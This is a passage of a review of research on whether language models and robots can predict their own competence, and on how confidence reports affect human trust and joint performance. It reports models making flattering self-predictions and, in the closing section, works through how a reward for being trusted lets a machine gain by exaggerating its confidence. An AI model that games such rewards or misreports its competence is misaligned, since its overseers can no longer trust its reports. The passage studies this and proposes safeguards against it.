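Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made this comparison for language models in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured behaviour in nine evaluations, including answering exam questions, giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, lying under pressure and breaking an airline's rules for a persistent customer. Six of the twelve entries were small and medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without reasoning.

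Each evaluation had several conditions, such as exam questions on different subjects. The researchers measured how often the model behaved in a certain way in each condition, then asked it to predict those rates. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is no correlation.

Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to a mistaken user 0% of the time in every subject, so its predictions can't show in which subjects it gives in most. When it was given the exact questions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with its behaviour. The average behaviour of the other models, which can be measured without asking Llama anything, had a correlation of 0.37 with Llama's behaviour.

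The averages over models and evaluations look similar:

| Information | Who or what the prediction comes from | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's results in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's results in other conditions | A different model, about this one | 0.28 |
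| Exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test items | Other models, about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Their average | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking a model about itself did not. The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. The 0.35 may overstate how well the other models predict, because it comes from the average of their answers, and averaging cancels some individual errors. In a fairer comparison, which took one model's answers at a time, the answers had an average correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with another model's.

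Self-knowledge may explain a small part of how well models predict their own behaviour. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for the other models' average behaviour, predictions from the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with the remaining variation. But a model could achieve this by reading the items carefully, without knowing anything particular about itself.

The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. In evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that had only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the exam questions, they predicted higher scores for themselves, which fits the overconfidence of software agents. The larger models' reports were not detectably more accurate than the smaller models' reports, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

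### Why capability is a weak test

Of the nine evaluations, the one using exam questions comes closest to testing whether a model can predict its success at a task. Forecasts that a model made after seeing the exact questions had a correlation of 0.43 with its accuracy across subjects, while the other models' average accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with it. The other models' results are therefore a better guide than the model's own forecasts to which subjects will be hard for it.

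But this comparison reveals little about self-knowledge, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of measurable variation that is specific to one model as

1 − (*r*/*c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's results and the other models' average. The ceiling *c* is the correlation a perfect predictor would achieve. It is below 1 because the measured rates are noisy, with only 20 questions per subject. For example, if *r* is 0.83 and *c* is 0.85, the share is about 5%. The actual estimate for the exam questions was about 4%.

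Suppose a model knew all its peculiarities, such as an unusual weakness in one branch of law. With so little variation specific to the model, this knowledge would hardly improve a forecast based on the other models' results. An observer without it would lose almost nothing, so a model's failure to beat the observer is weak evidence that it lacks such knowledge. (Its 0.43 is still a poor score, since it could have predicted much of the shared pattern too.)

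The exam also tests more than self-knowledge, because a model might foresee exactly what it will answer and still not know whether the answer is right. Forecasts can also be consistently too high or too low and still have a high correlation or a high AUROC.

The airline evaluations are a better test, because as much as 97% of the measurable variation was specific to the model. When models predicted how often they would break the rules, their predictions had a correlation of 0.11 with their actual behavior, compared with −0.09 when they answered about AI agents in general. For passing the customer to a human, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.02. Self-knowledge would produce a difference in this direction, but each model's correlation is based on only seven conditions, and other models' answers about themselves predicted its behavior about as well, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.21. The models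 also saw only the start of each conversation, so they may have done poorly because long conversations are hard to predict.

### Training a model on its own record

A model that predicts its own behaviour poorly could be trained on a record of that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models. This training improved the models' predictions for the kind of question they were trained on, but it also changed how they behaved.

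Suppose a model gives in to 40% of mistaken objections about law. After training on this record, it predicts 40%, but the training has also changed its network and it now gives in to 25%, so the prediction is out of date. The researchers could measure it again and retrain it, but its behaviour might change again. The prediction becomes accurate only if another round of training eventually leaves the behaviour unchanged. A separate predictor avoids this problem because training it doesn't change the model.

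The improvements also did not generalize. Training on overall rates did not help a model predict its behaviour from the exact items, and training on individual prompts did not help it predict its overall tendencies.

### Evidence of inside knowledge

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found in *Looking Inward* that a model could predict some things about itself better than other models could predict them. They gave a model a prompt and asked about the response it would give, such as what the second character would be or whether a number it gave would be even. The model had to answer without first working through the response.

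Before training, models predicted their own responses about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new kinds of prompts, Llama predicted its own responses correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted its own responses better than the other model did, so greater general ability can't explain both results. With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%, still below Llama's 48.5%.

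In another test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it how its answers had changed. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model briefly simulates its response and then works out the response's second character. This would explain why models' advantage in predicting themselves disappeared on longer outputs. Models could not predict the protagonist's name in a story they would write, or the length of a response. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?". It scored 74.5%, and GPT-4o scored 76.5% when predicting Llama.

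*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the further objection that one model may predict another well simply because the two are similar. After controlling for that similarity, it concludes that the models do not introspect about their knowledge of language.

Binder's results are compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's. A network may compute its next word, or something close to it, while it answers a question about that word. But nothing it computes for a single prompt contains its success rate over hundreds of prompts. Predicting the outcome of a forty-step software task is also much more like predicting the story than predicting the second character.

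### Reading the internal activity

A model's internal activity might help predict whether it will succeed at a task, even if what it says about itself doesn't. Researchers test this with a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict an outcome from the numbers inside the network. A probe relies on the model's track record as well as its internal activity, because it learns from past successes and failures.

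In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read the activity of six open models after each question but before the first word of the answer. They averaged the activity separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, then subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a direction in the space of possible activity, and a new question scores higher the further its activity lies in that direction. As few as 160 trivia questions were enough to find a direction that worked well.

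They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with an outside predictor. The outside predictor learned from the same model's results but had only a numerical summary of each question's text. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, with the probe and the outside predictor both trained on trivia:

| Questions | Stated confidence | Outside predictor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
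| Trivia | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Countries of cities | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Olympic medals | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

For the five smaller models, the outside predictor did slightly better than the probe on trivia. On the three new sets of factual questions, the probe did better in 17 of 18 comparisons across the six models. The probe seems to have learned a general sign of whether the model can answer a factual question correctly, while the outside predictor had learned which trivia topics the model tends to get wrong. On word problems, neither predicted performance well for any model.

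This comparison controls for the text of the question, but not for what another language model would compute from it. Another model's activity might also show that a question is obscure. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by predicting a model's success either from its own activity or from another model's. On the full sets of questions, probes on the model's own activity did no better in mathematics, and on factual questions they did better for only one of the three main models.

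The models usually succeeded and failed on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones, so Ashuach and colleagues looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On those, a probe on the model's own activity did about 5% better for factual questions, but still no better for mathematics. This makes sense if each model has stored a slightly different set of facts, so that only its own activity shows whether it has retrieved the relevant one.

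The 5% overstates the practical benefit because it applies only to the minority of questions on which the models differ, and nobody can identify those in advance. Selecting these questions also puts the outside model at a disadvantage, because any sign in its activity that it will succeed wrongly suggests that the first model will too.

In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained a probe to predict whether three small coding models, acting as agents, succeeded at tasks of up to ten turns. The probe used each model's internal activity at the end of each action, averaged over the attempt. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on command-line, database and Python tasks. It beat Zhang, Xiong and Wu's calibrator, which uses only token probabilities, in eight of nine comparisons.

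Mammen and colleagues tested every method on the same attempts and kept test attempts out of the training data. But they did not compare the probe with a predictor that reads the task, or with another model that reads the agent's commands. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise hard tasks, which an outsider could do too. They also trained and tested the probe on the same type of task. The probe used the whole attempt, so its scores don't show how early it could warn a user.

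### Predicting from the record

An outside predictor needs no access to the network. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained a small language model on the records of eight models to judge whether those models' answers were right. For Llama 3.1 8B's answers to exam questions, its AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.86 when trained on that model's record alone. It also beat the much larger Llama 3 70B's own confidence by 0.265. It generalized better to new models than to new sets of questions, though recalibrating it on 5% of a new set largely fixed its probabilities.

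Xiao and colleagues also found that models predict their own correctness no better than other models do, but one of their main comparisons is weak evidence for this. Without seeing the answers, Llama 3 70B predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5 72B scored 78.2% at the same kind of prediction. Llama answers 78.3% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have been about as accurate.

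These predictors can judge an answer or a question, but they don't explain what makes a question hard. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate over 16,000 test questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of particular fields and how unusual the question is. Most ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A further rating measured how hard the answer is to guess. They then trained a simple predictor for each of 15 models to turn these ratings into a probability of success.

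| Test questions | AUROC from demand ratings | AUROC from question text | Calibration error from demand ratings | Calibration error from question text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The predictor that used the question text was a language model trained on each system's results. It did as well as the predictor that used demand ratings on familiar tasks but lost more accuracy on new ones, probably because a topic or phrase that is associated with difficulty in one benchmark may not be in another. The demand-based predictor also lost accuracy, especially for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the newest kind of model in the test, its AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

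*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies a similar approach to jobs. Experts rate how much each ability matters for a task, and the method compares those ratings with the system's profile to produce a suitability score. The score can help someone choose between systems, but it does not estimate the chance of success.

Most of these tests used single questions. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predicted success on software tasks with a formula from educational testing:

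*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *β*))

Here *θ* is the agent's ability and *β* is the task's difficulty. An agent with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of succeeding at a task of difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at one of difficulty 3. An agent's ability is the sum of one number for its language model and another for its *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. To estimate the difficulty of a new task, a language model rates features such as how much specialised knowledge the task needs, and a formula fitted to past tasks converts the ratings into a difficulty.

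The table gives AUROCs for two benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and GSO. In GSO, agents have to make software run faster. The last column shows the AUROC the formula can reach when it is fitted to all the results, including those it is meant to predict.

| Tasks to predict | Average success rate only | With task ratings | Fitted to all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, other tasks from it known | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
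| SWE-bench Pro, none known | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| GSO, other tasks from it known | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| GSO, none known | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The ratings help, even on an unfamiliar benchmark, but they are based on a correct solution and the hidden tests as well as the task description. Someone about to give an agent a new task doesn't have the solution or the tests. When Ge and colleagues used only the description, with other tasks from the benchmark known, the AUROC was 0.72 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.71 on GSO. The GSO result is no better than using the agent's average success rate.

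These scores also can't be compared with the AUROCs of agents' own advance estimates on SWE-bench Pro. These scores combine many agents of different ability, so a predictor can score well just by giving the stronger agents a higher chance of success.

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, used results from 497 agents on 17 benchmarks. When they gave every task the same difficulty, so that predictions relied only on differences between agents, they still got an AUROC of 0.715. They then removed the benefit of those differences by testing how well a predictor could rank tasks by difficulty within a benchmark. Its inputs included a summary of the task, a language model's reasoning about it, and how uncertain other models were as they read that reasoning. The rank correlation was 0.40 when the predictor had trained on other tasks from the same benchmark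 and 0.23 when it had not. Outside observers can therefore predict which tasks agents will find hard, but not very well when the tasks are unlike those used for training.

### Who should make the prediction?

Calibrated trust requires a good prediction, whether or not the machine makes it. If a shopkeeper can predict deliveries better from a notebook than from the robot's report, the shopkeeper should use the notebook. A predictor can also combine sources. Cao and colleagues' correctness model, for example, was a separate program that used a robot's own measurements to judge that robot's forecasts.

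The choice often depends on access. Only the company that runs a closed language model can read its internal activity, but a customer can record its results. The customer has no record of a new agent, though a few well-chosen tests can help. Ge and colleagues first estimate the agent's ability from the known results of its language model and scaffold, then test it on the tasks whose outcomes are hardest to predict. The initial estimate was as accurate as one based on about ten random tasks, but it isn't available for an entirely new language model.

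A machine's advantage may come from what it can measure at the time of the job. Suppose the delivery robot can test its wheels' grip at the shop door. The grip is good on half of wet days, when the robot succeeds 90% of the time, and poor on the other half, when it succeeds 30% of the time. Its average in rain is still 60%, so a shopkeeper who knows only the weather doesn't send it out in rain. With the grip reading, the shopkeeper can send it out on wet days when the grip is good, which raises the shop's earnings from 0.64 to 0.70 a job.

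The shop's computer could produce the same 90% or 30% forecast if the robot sent it the reading to combine with the record. But if a wheel starts to slip halfway across a road, there may be no time to send anything, and the robot will have to make the estimate itself.

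## What happens to trust and joint performance when a machine reports its competence?

A robot that detects a slipping wheel halfway across a road may have to act on its own. When there is time to involve a person, its estimate helps only if it changes what that person does. Norton and colleagues describe the path from estimate to action as a cycle:

1. The robot assesses its proficiency.
2. It communicates the assessment.
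3. The person forms an understanding of it and shows that understanding, for example by asking a question.
4. The robot perceives the response and infers what the person understood or intends.

After that, the robot either explains its assessment again or makes a new one. If someone asks why it expects to drop a bin of screws, it can repeat the warning with more detail. If they lighten the bin, the chance of dropping it changes and the robot needs a new estimate. A robot that can't sense the person's response skips the last stage, so it can't tell whether they understood the warning.

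The cycle can fail at any stage. The delivery robot may report a 95% chance of success in rain because its rain sensor is broken. It may correctly estimate 60% but describe itself as "fairly confident", which the shopkeeper takes to mean 80%. The shopkeeper may understand the 60% and send the robot out anyway from habit. Or the robot may treat the shopkeeper's decision as a sign of over-trust when nobody else could make the delivery.

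A person who ignores a machine's warnings can reduce joint performance as much as a machine that fails to give them. If the rain sensor works perfectly but the shopkeeper ignores half the warnings, the shop earns 0.58 a job, the same as when the sensor misses half the wet jobs.

### Driving with and without a forecast

In 2022, Conlon and colleagues tested whether advance reports of competence change how people use a robot. They recruited 155 people online to get simulated robots across a grid about 30 squares wide. Hitting a crater ended the mission, and patches of debris knocked the robot off course when it drove itself. Participants could see only the area around the robot and the parts of the grid it had already explored. At any time they could drive by hand, let the robot drive or abort the mission.

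The robot gave no report on some missions and first stated its confidence on others, as in "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". Some participants got informed reports, which the robot based on 100 simulated trips, while others got reports that the researchers picked at random. The researchers also varied how well the robots drove.

Teams with informed reports had significantly fewer failures than teams without reports, but they aborted more missions. Participants' trust in the robot rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. How well the robot drove had a much larger effect on trust, about one standard deviation.

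The extra aborted missions may have been good decisions. Participants started each mission with 5 points and lost all of them if the robot ended up in a crater, 3 if they aborted, and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. Aborting at the start therefore left 2 points, while letting the robot drive the whole way earned 5*p* on average, where *p* was its chance of success, so aborting was better if *p* was below 40%. Driving the full width by hand used up about 3 points, as much as aborting, and could still end in a crater. But aborting a mission that the robot would have completed wasted 3 points, so a fall in failures doesn't by itself show that the teams earned more.

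To measure who held control, Conlon and colleagues used the *control proportion*:

(robot's moves − participant's moves) / (robot's moves + participant's moves)

The value is +1 if the robot makes every move and −1 if the participant does. If the robot makes 24 moves and the participant makes 6, it is 0.6. The researchers treat this value as an objective measure of trust, but it measures reliance, which also depends on how many points each choice loses.

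Participants took more control after the robot reported "bad" or "very bad" confidence than after it reported "good" or "very good". They also tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. A robot that assesses itself inaccurately can therefore lead people to the wrong decision.

Even the informed reports may have been wrong for some robots. Conlon and colleagues describe simulations in which the robot always follows its plan, but the robots that drove badly chose half their moves at random. If the researchers used the same simulations for these robots, the reports were overconfident, which could partly explain why they did little to improve trust.

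A second paper, *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), studied reports of how a robot would do relative to the operator's expectations. A robot might report good confidence to an operator who will accept a slow trip and bad confidence to one who needs it to arrive within a minute. The reports improved performance, helped operators choose when to let the robot drive, and this time also increased trust.

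In an earlier study that Israelsen and colleagues describe, 255 people approved or cancelled deliveries by the doughnut truck. They lost a lot of pay if the gang caught a truck they had approved, and a little if they cancelled. People who saw the scores for both expected outcome and solver quality completed more deliveries than the other groups, but reported only slightly more trust.

Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small rise in trust as reasonable calibration, because the deliveries were difficult and a large rise would have been unjustified. This is plausible, but a small rise could also mean that the reports hardly affected trust. The evidence for calibration would be better if trust rose for deliveries the truck could complete and fell for those it couldn't.

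### More trust or better trust?

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) applied a similar standard in their review of the field, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*. They excluded studies that only tested whether something raised or lowered trust, without relating trust to what the system could do. That left 96 of more than 1,000 papers, none of which reported a field study.

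*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared two image classifiers that each labelled 80% of images correctly. One used the probability it gave to its chosen label as its confidence. The other took its confidence from a second network, trained to output 1 when the label was correct and 0 when it was wrong.

Each participant worked through 50 images with each classifier. For each image, the classifier output either a request for help or a statement that it needed none, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to take over. After deciding, the participant saw the classifier's label and confidence, and rated their overall trust in it. The results below are averages from the first round of eight people. The last row is calculated from the two counts above it.

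| | Raw confidence | Learned self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Team's accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong labels the person let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Times the person took over needlessly | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Correct decisions about whether to take over | 72% | 87% |

Participants reported 34% more trust in the classifier with learned self-assessment. In a second round with eight people, the difference was 52%. Warmsley and colleagues summarise the two rounds as about 40% more trust and 5% better team performance.

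The classifier deserved this extra trust if people were trusting it to either label an image correctly or ask for help. If they were trusting it to label images without help, they had no reason to trust it more, because both classifiers were equally accurate. The trust ratings don't distinguish between these two kinds of trust.

The participants' decisions are better evidence of calibration. Unnecessary takeovers and missed errors both fell by about half, so participants must have become better at telling when to rely on the classifier. If they had just trusted it more in every case, they would have taken over less often but let more errors through.

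The study had only 16 participants, all engineers and scientists at HRL with prior AI experience. The researchers also work there and have applied for a patent on the system. The effect on trust in the first round was large and statistically significant, but its size could be quite different for other people. The images were clear pictures of things like cats and ships, which participants could easily label themselves. A person supervising a medical classifier may not know the answer even after it prompts them for help.

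An earlier experiment, published by Ingram and colleagues in 2021, found no such benefit. According to Warmsley and colleagues, showing people an image classifier's raw confidence did not increase their trust, which mostly followed the classifier's accuracy. Warmsley and colleagues suspect that the raw confidence was too poor a guide to whether a label was right. Their own comparison supports this, since good self-assessment worked better than poor self-assessment. But both of their classifiers reported confidence and asked for help, so the comparison does not show that a report works better than no report. The requests for help may also have mattered more than the confidence numbers, since participants saw each number only after they had decided.

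Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, propose a way to tell whether people's trust has become more accurate or has only increased. In their planned game, people share a sorting job with a software agent that can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time. They choose how much of the work to give it and regularly rate their trust in it. If a similar game added confidence reports, useful reports should raise trust in the most capable agent and lower it in the least capable one. Reports that raised trust in all three agents would reassure people without helping them tell the agents apart.

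### Reporting only when trust seems wrong

Reading each report takes attention, so some systems report only when a person seems to trust them too much or too little. Warmsley and colleagues describe several of these *adaptive* schemes. Okamura and Yamada's 2020 system gives a cue when it detects over-trust or under-trust, and the cues improved both trust and team performance. Fukuchi and Yamada's 2023 system predicts how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without a confidence display. It shows the display if the machine will probably succeed and the display would make reliance more likely. This reduced the number of displays while avoiding over- and under-reliance.

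A robot can also adapt its work to a person's trust. In a table-clearing task studied by Chen and colleagues in 2018, the robot cleared low-risk objects while trust was low and moved on to high-risk ones when trust was high.

Adaptive systems have to infer things they can't observe about a person, such as whether the person trusts them too much. Suppose the delivery robot estimates a 60% chance of success in rain and the shopkeeper sends it out anyway. At the usual stakes, this suggests that the shopkeeper trusts the robot too much, and the robot should warn them. But if the parcel is cheap enough, the shopkeeper is right to send the robot. Sending it may also be reasonable if the shopkeeper has a sprained ankle, which makes delivering by hand harder than usual. The robot can't infer over-trust from the decision unless it knows the stakes and the shopkeeper's alternative.

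People may also ignore a request for help because they are busy. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) includes this possibility in its model of a supervisor who has to track moving targets while a robot collects objects. Interruptions are ambiguous too. *When To Seek Help* (2024) counts an interruption as a bad experience with the robot, because the supervisor stepped in expecting it to fail. That may fairly reflect the supervisor's trust, but the interruption prevents anyone from finding out whether the robot would have succeeded.

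HRL's first scheme could make over-trust worse by giving fewer warnings to the people who most needed them. The classifier requested help when its confidence was below a threshold, initially 50%. The threshold dropped five points each time a participant refused a request and rose five points each time they took over without one. If someone who trusted the classifier too much refused three requests, the threshold would fall to 35%, and the classifier would no longer request help with a label that had 40% confidence.

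In the second round, a neural network predicted each participant's trust, typically to within about two points on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants rated their overall trust with their previous rating in view, so their ratings probably changed slowly, which would make them easier to predict. Prediction was also easier because the network used whether each label had been right, which a working system may not learn until much later. Both classifiers used the adaptive scheme, so the experiment can't show whether that scheme works better than a fixed threshold.

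A system can avoid these inferences by reporting when its own situation changes. Conlon and colleagues warned that an advance report soon goes out of date on a long or complex task. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), the robot reassesses its chances only when it observes something unexpected. This partly checks whether the robot's model is still valid, which the Colorado group's earlier scores did not do.

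The robot measures surprise by adding up the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the one it observes. Suppose its model gives four possible positions probabilities of 70%, 20%, 7% and 3%. If it finds itself in the third position, only the last is less likely, so the score is 0.03. A low score means a big surprise. With a threshold of 0.05, the robot would then run new simulations and issue a new report. In simulated trials, checking for surprise took 0.003 seconds and a full reassessment took 46 seconds, so reassessing only after a surprise saves a lot of computing.

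In ten demonstrations, researchers put a box in a real robot's path. The robot reported "very bad confidence", the supervisor drove it around the box, and the robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished the trip. The supervisor was the paper's first author, so the demonstrations show that the method can work but not how other people would respond.

### How people read a language model's confidence

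Readers mostly have to infer a language model's confidence from its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 301 people. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities and did not show to participants.

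People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. They also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less accurately than the models' internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

Part of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right, which may be less than participants expected. But this wouldn't explain the effect of length.

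When the explanations began with words that matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old, but later work finds related problems. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) finds that people rely too much on overconfident models in more than one language. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that the confidence models report depends more on their commitment to an answer than on whether it is right. Clearer wording can't fix that, because it would only help people understand a misleading estimate.

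*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that models should express doubt somewhat as people do. But *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds that language models assign higher probabilities than people do to words such as "likely", though they rank these words in much the same order. Suppose "likely" means 80% to a model and 70% to people. When the model is 80% confident, it writes "likely" and readers understand 70%. This mismatch makes readers underestimate the model's confidence, so it can't explain why Steyvers's participants overestimated a model's accuracy. They may have done so because the default explanations expressed too little doubt.

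A number would avoid this confusion, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that numerical estimates are hard to act on because they leave out the source of the uncertainty. It cites a fact-checking study in which people found explanations of a model's uncertainty more helpful than only its verdict and a number.

The effect of reporting uncertainty also depends on which part of an answer the uncertainty applies to. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marks on individual words, on the relations stated in an answer, and on the answer as a whole. Marks on words made people agree with the model more often but did not help them find its errors. Marks on relations or on the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers.

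Marks on relations also led people to click fewer links, do fewer web searches, and report relying more on the AI. They seem to have used the model's information about its own uncertainty instead of checking elsewhere. That saves effort if the marks are accurate, but it makes people less likely to find errors the marks miss.

### Confident and wrong

People can learn to discount a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the correct answers relied less on a language model when its advice was less reliable. But a consistently unhelpful model still persuaded them 61% of the time when they had been unsure of their own answer. That rate fell to 21%, not significantly above chance, only when people started out very confident and received feedback. Feedback therefore helps least when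 people know little about a question, which is when they have most reason to ask a machine.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, but citations could also increase trust even when they gave an answer little support. A record of the machine's past reports may be more useful than citations, because it lets people correct the machine's next estimate of its own performance even if its explanation is convincing.

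### Reports that people ignore

People sometimes check more of a machine's work than they need to, even when it flags every error. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) had 130 people correct the labels a classifier gave to pictures of animals. Each grid of 15 pictures had five wrong labels, and the classifier gave all five a yellow border for low confidence. Participants could have found every error by checking only the yellow pictures, yet some checked all 15. One noticed that only the low-confidence labels were wrong, but wrote "I still didn't trust it".

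It was partly reasonable for participants to check everything. Even if the other ten labels in the first grid are all correct, the true error rate for such labels could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. After five grids and 50 correct labels, the upper limit is still about 6%. Participants lost 25 cents for every wrong label left at the end. They also had only five grids after two practice rounds, which gave them little time to learn that they could rely on the borders.

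Some participants may have relied on the classifier too much. When all the errors were on cats and dogs, which the classifier had learned to label, people corrected an average of 4.57 of the five. When the errors were on other animals, they worked faster but corrected only 4.25. Harris and colleagues suggest complacency as the reason but note that the difference was small and may be due to chance. None of the errors on other animals were in green pictures, so complacency could matter only if it made people careless with the yellow ones.

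A cautious machine can also leave people with too much work. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a language model's confidence is well calibrated but doesn't separate right and wrong answers well. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, the model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers. A person with 100 questions would get fewer than 40 answers and have to handle the rest, including at least 37 that the model had answered correctly. If the model instead gave every answer along with its confidence, the person could check only those where a mistake would matter.

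### When overstating pays

Training that rewards a machine for being trusted can teach it to overstate its competence. User ratings may create such a reward. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews evidence that methods that make people think before accepting advice can reduce over-reliance but get worse ratings. A company that selects for high ratings could therefore drop the version that helps people most. A robot rewarded for trust could also gain trust by choosing easy jobs, as the table-clearing robot did when trust was low, and then attempt a job it can't do.

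Israelsen and colleagues warn that an agent could learn to exploit flaws in the standard used to judge its competence, even if nobody intended it to. They recommend comparing its reports with actual results, for example by using the Brier score. The Brier score favours honest reports, but a small extra reward can undo this effect.

Suppose the delivery robot receives a penalty equal to the squared error of each report and a bonus whenever the shopkeeper sends it out. In rain, the honest report of 60% brings an average penalty of 0.24, and the shopkeeper keeps the robot at home. If the robot reports just above 75%, the shopkeeper sends it out, and the average penalty rises to 0.24 + 0.15², or about 0.26. The robot therefore gains by exaggerating whenever the bonus exceeds about 0.0225, while the shop loses an average of 0.60 on each wet job.

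This calculation assumes that someone can score the report even if the robot stays at home, but the shop never learns how a delivery that didn't happen would have gone. Hathidara's reward, one minus the squared error, encourages honest reports because it applies to every attempt. If the robot earned it only on jobs it was sent to do, it would stay at home and earn nothing by reporting honestly in rain, but would earn about 0.74 on average by reporting just above 75%. If the shop instead only subtracted the squared error, the robot could avoid every penalty by reporting low confidence and never going out.

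The shop can remove both incentives by choosing a few jobs at random, sending the robot on them whatever it reports, and rewarding it only for the accuracy of those reports. On these jobs, the robot gains nothing by persuading the shopkeeper to send it or keep it at home. Some of them will be wet deliveries that fail, so the shop should choose them from parcels that are cheap to replace.
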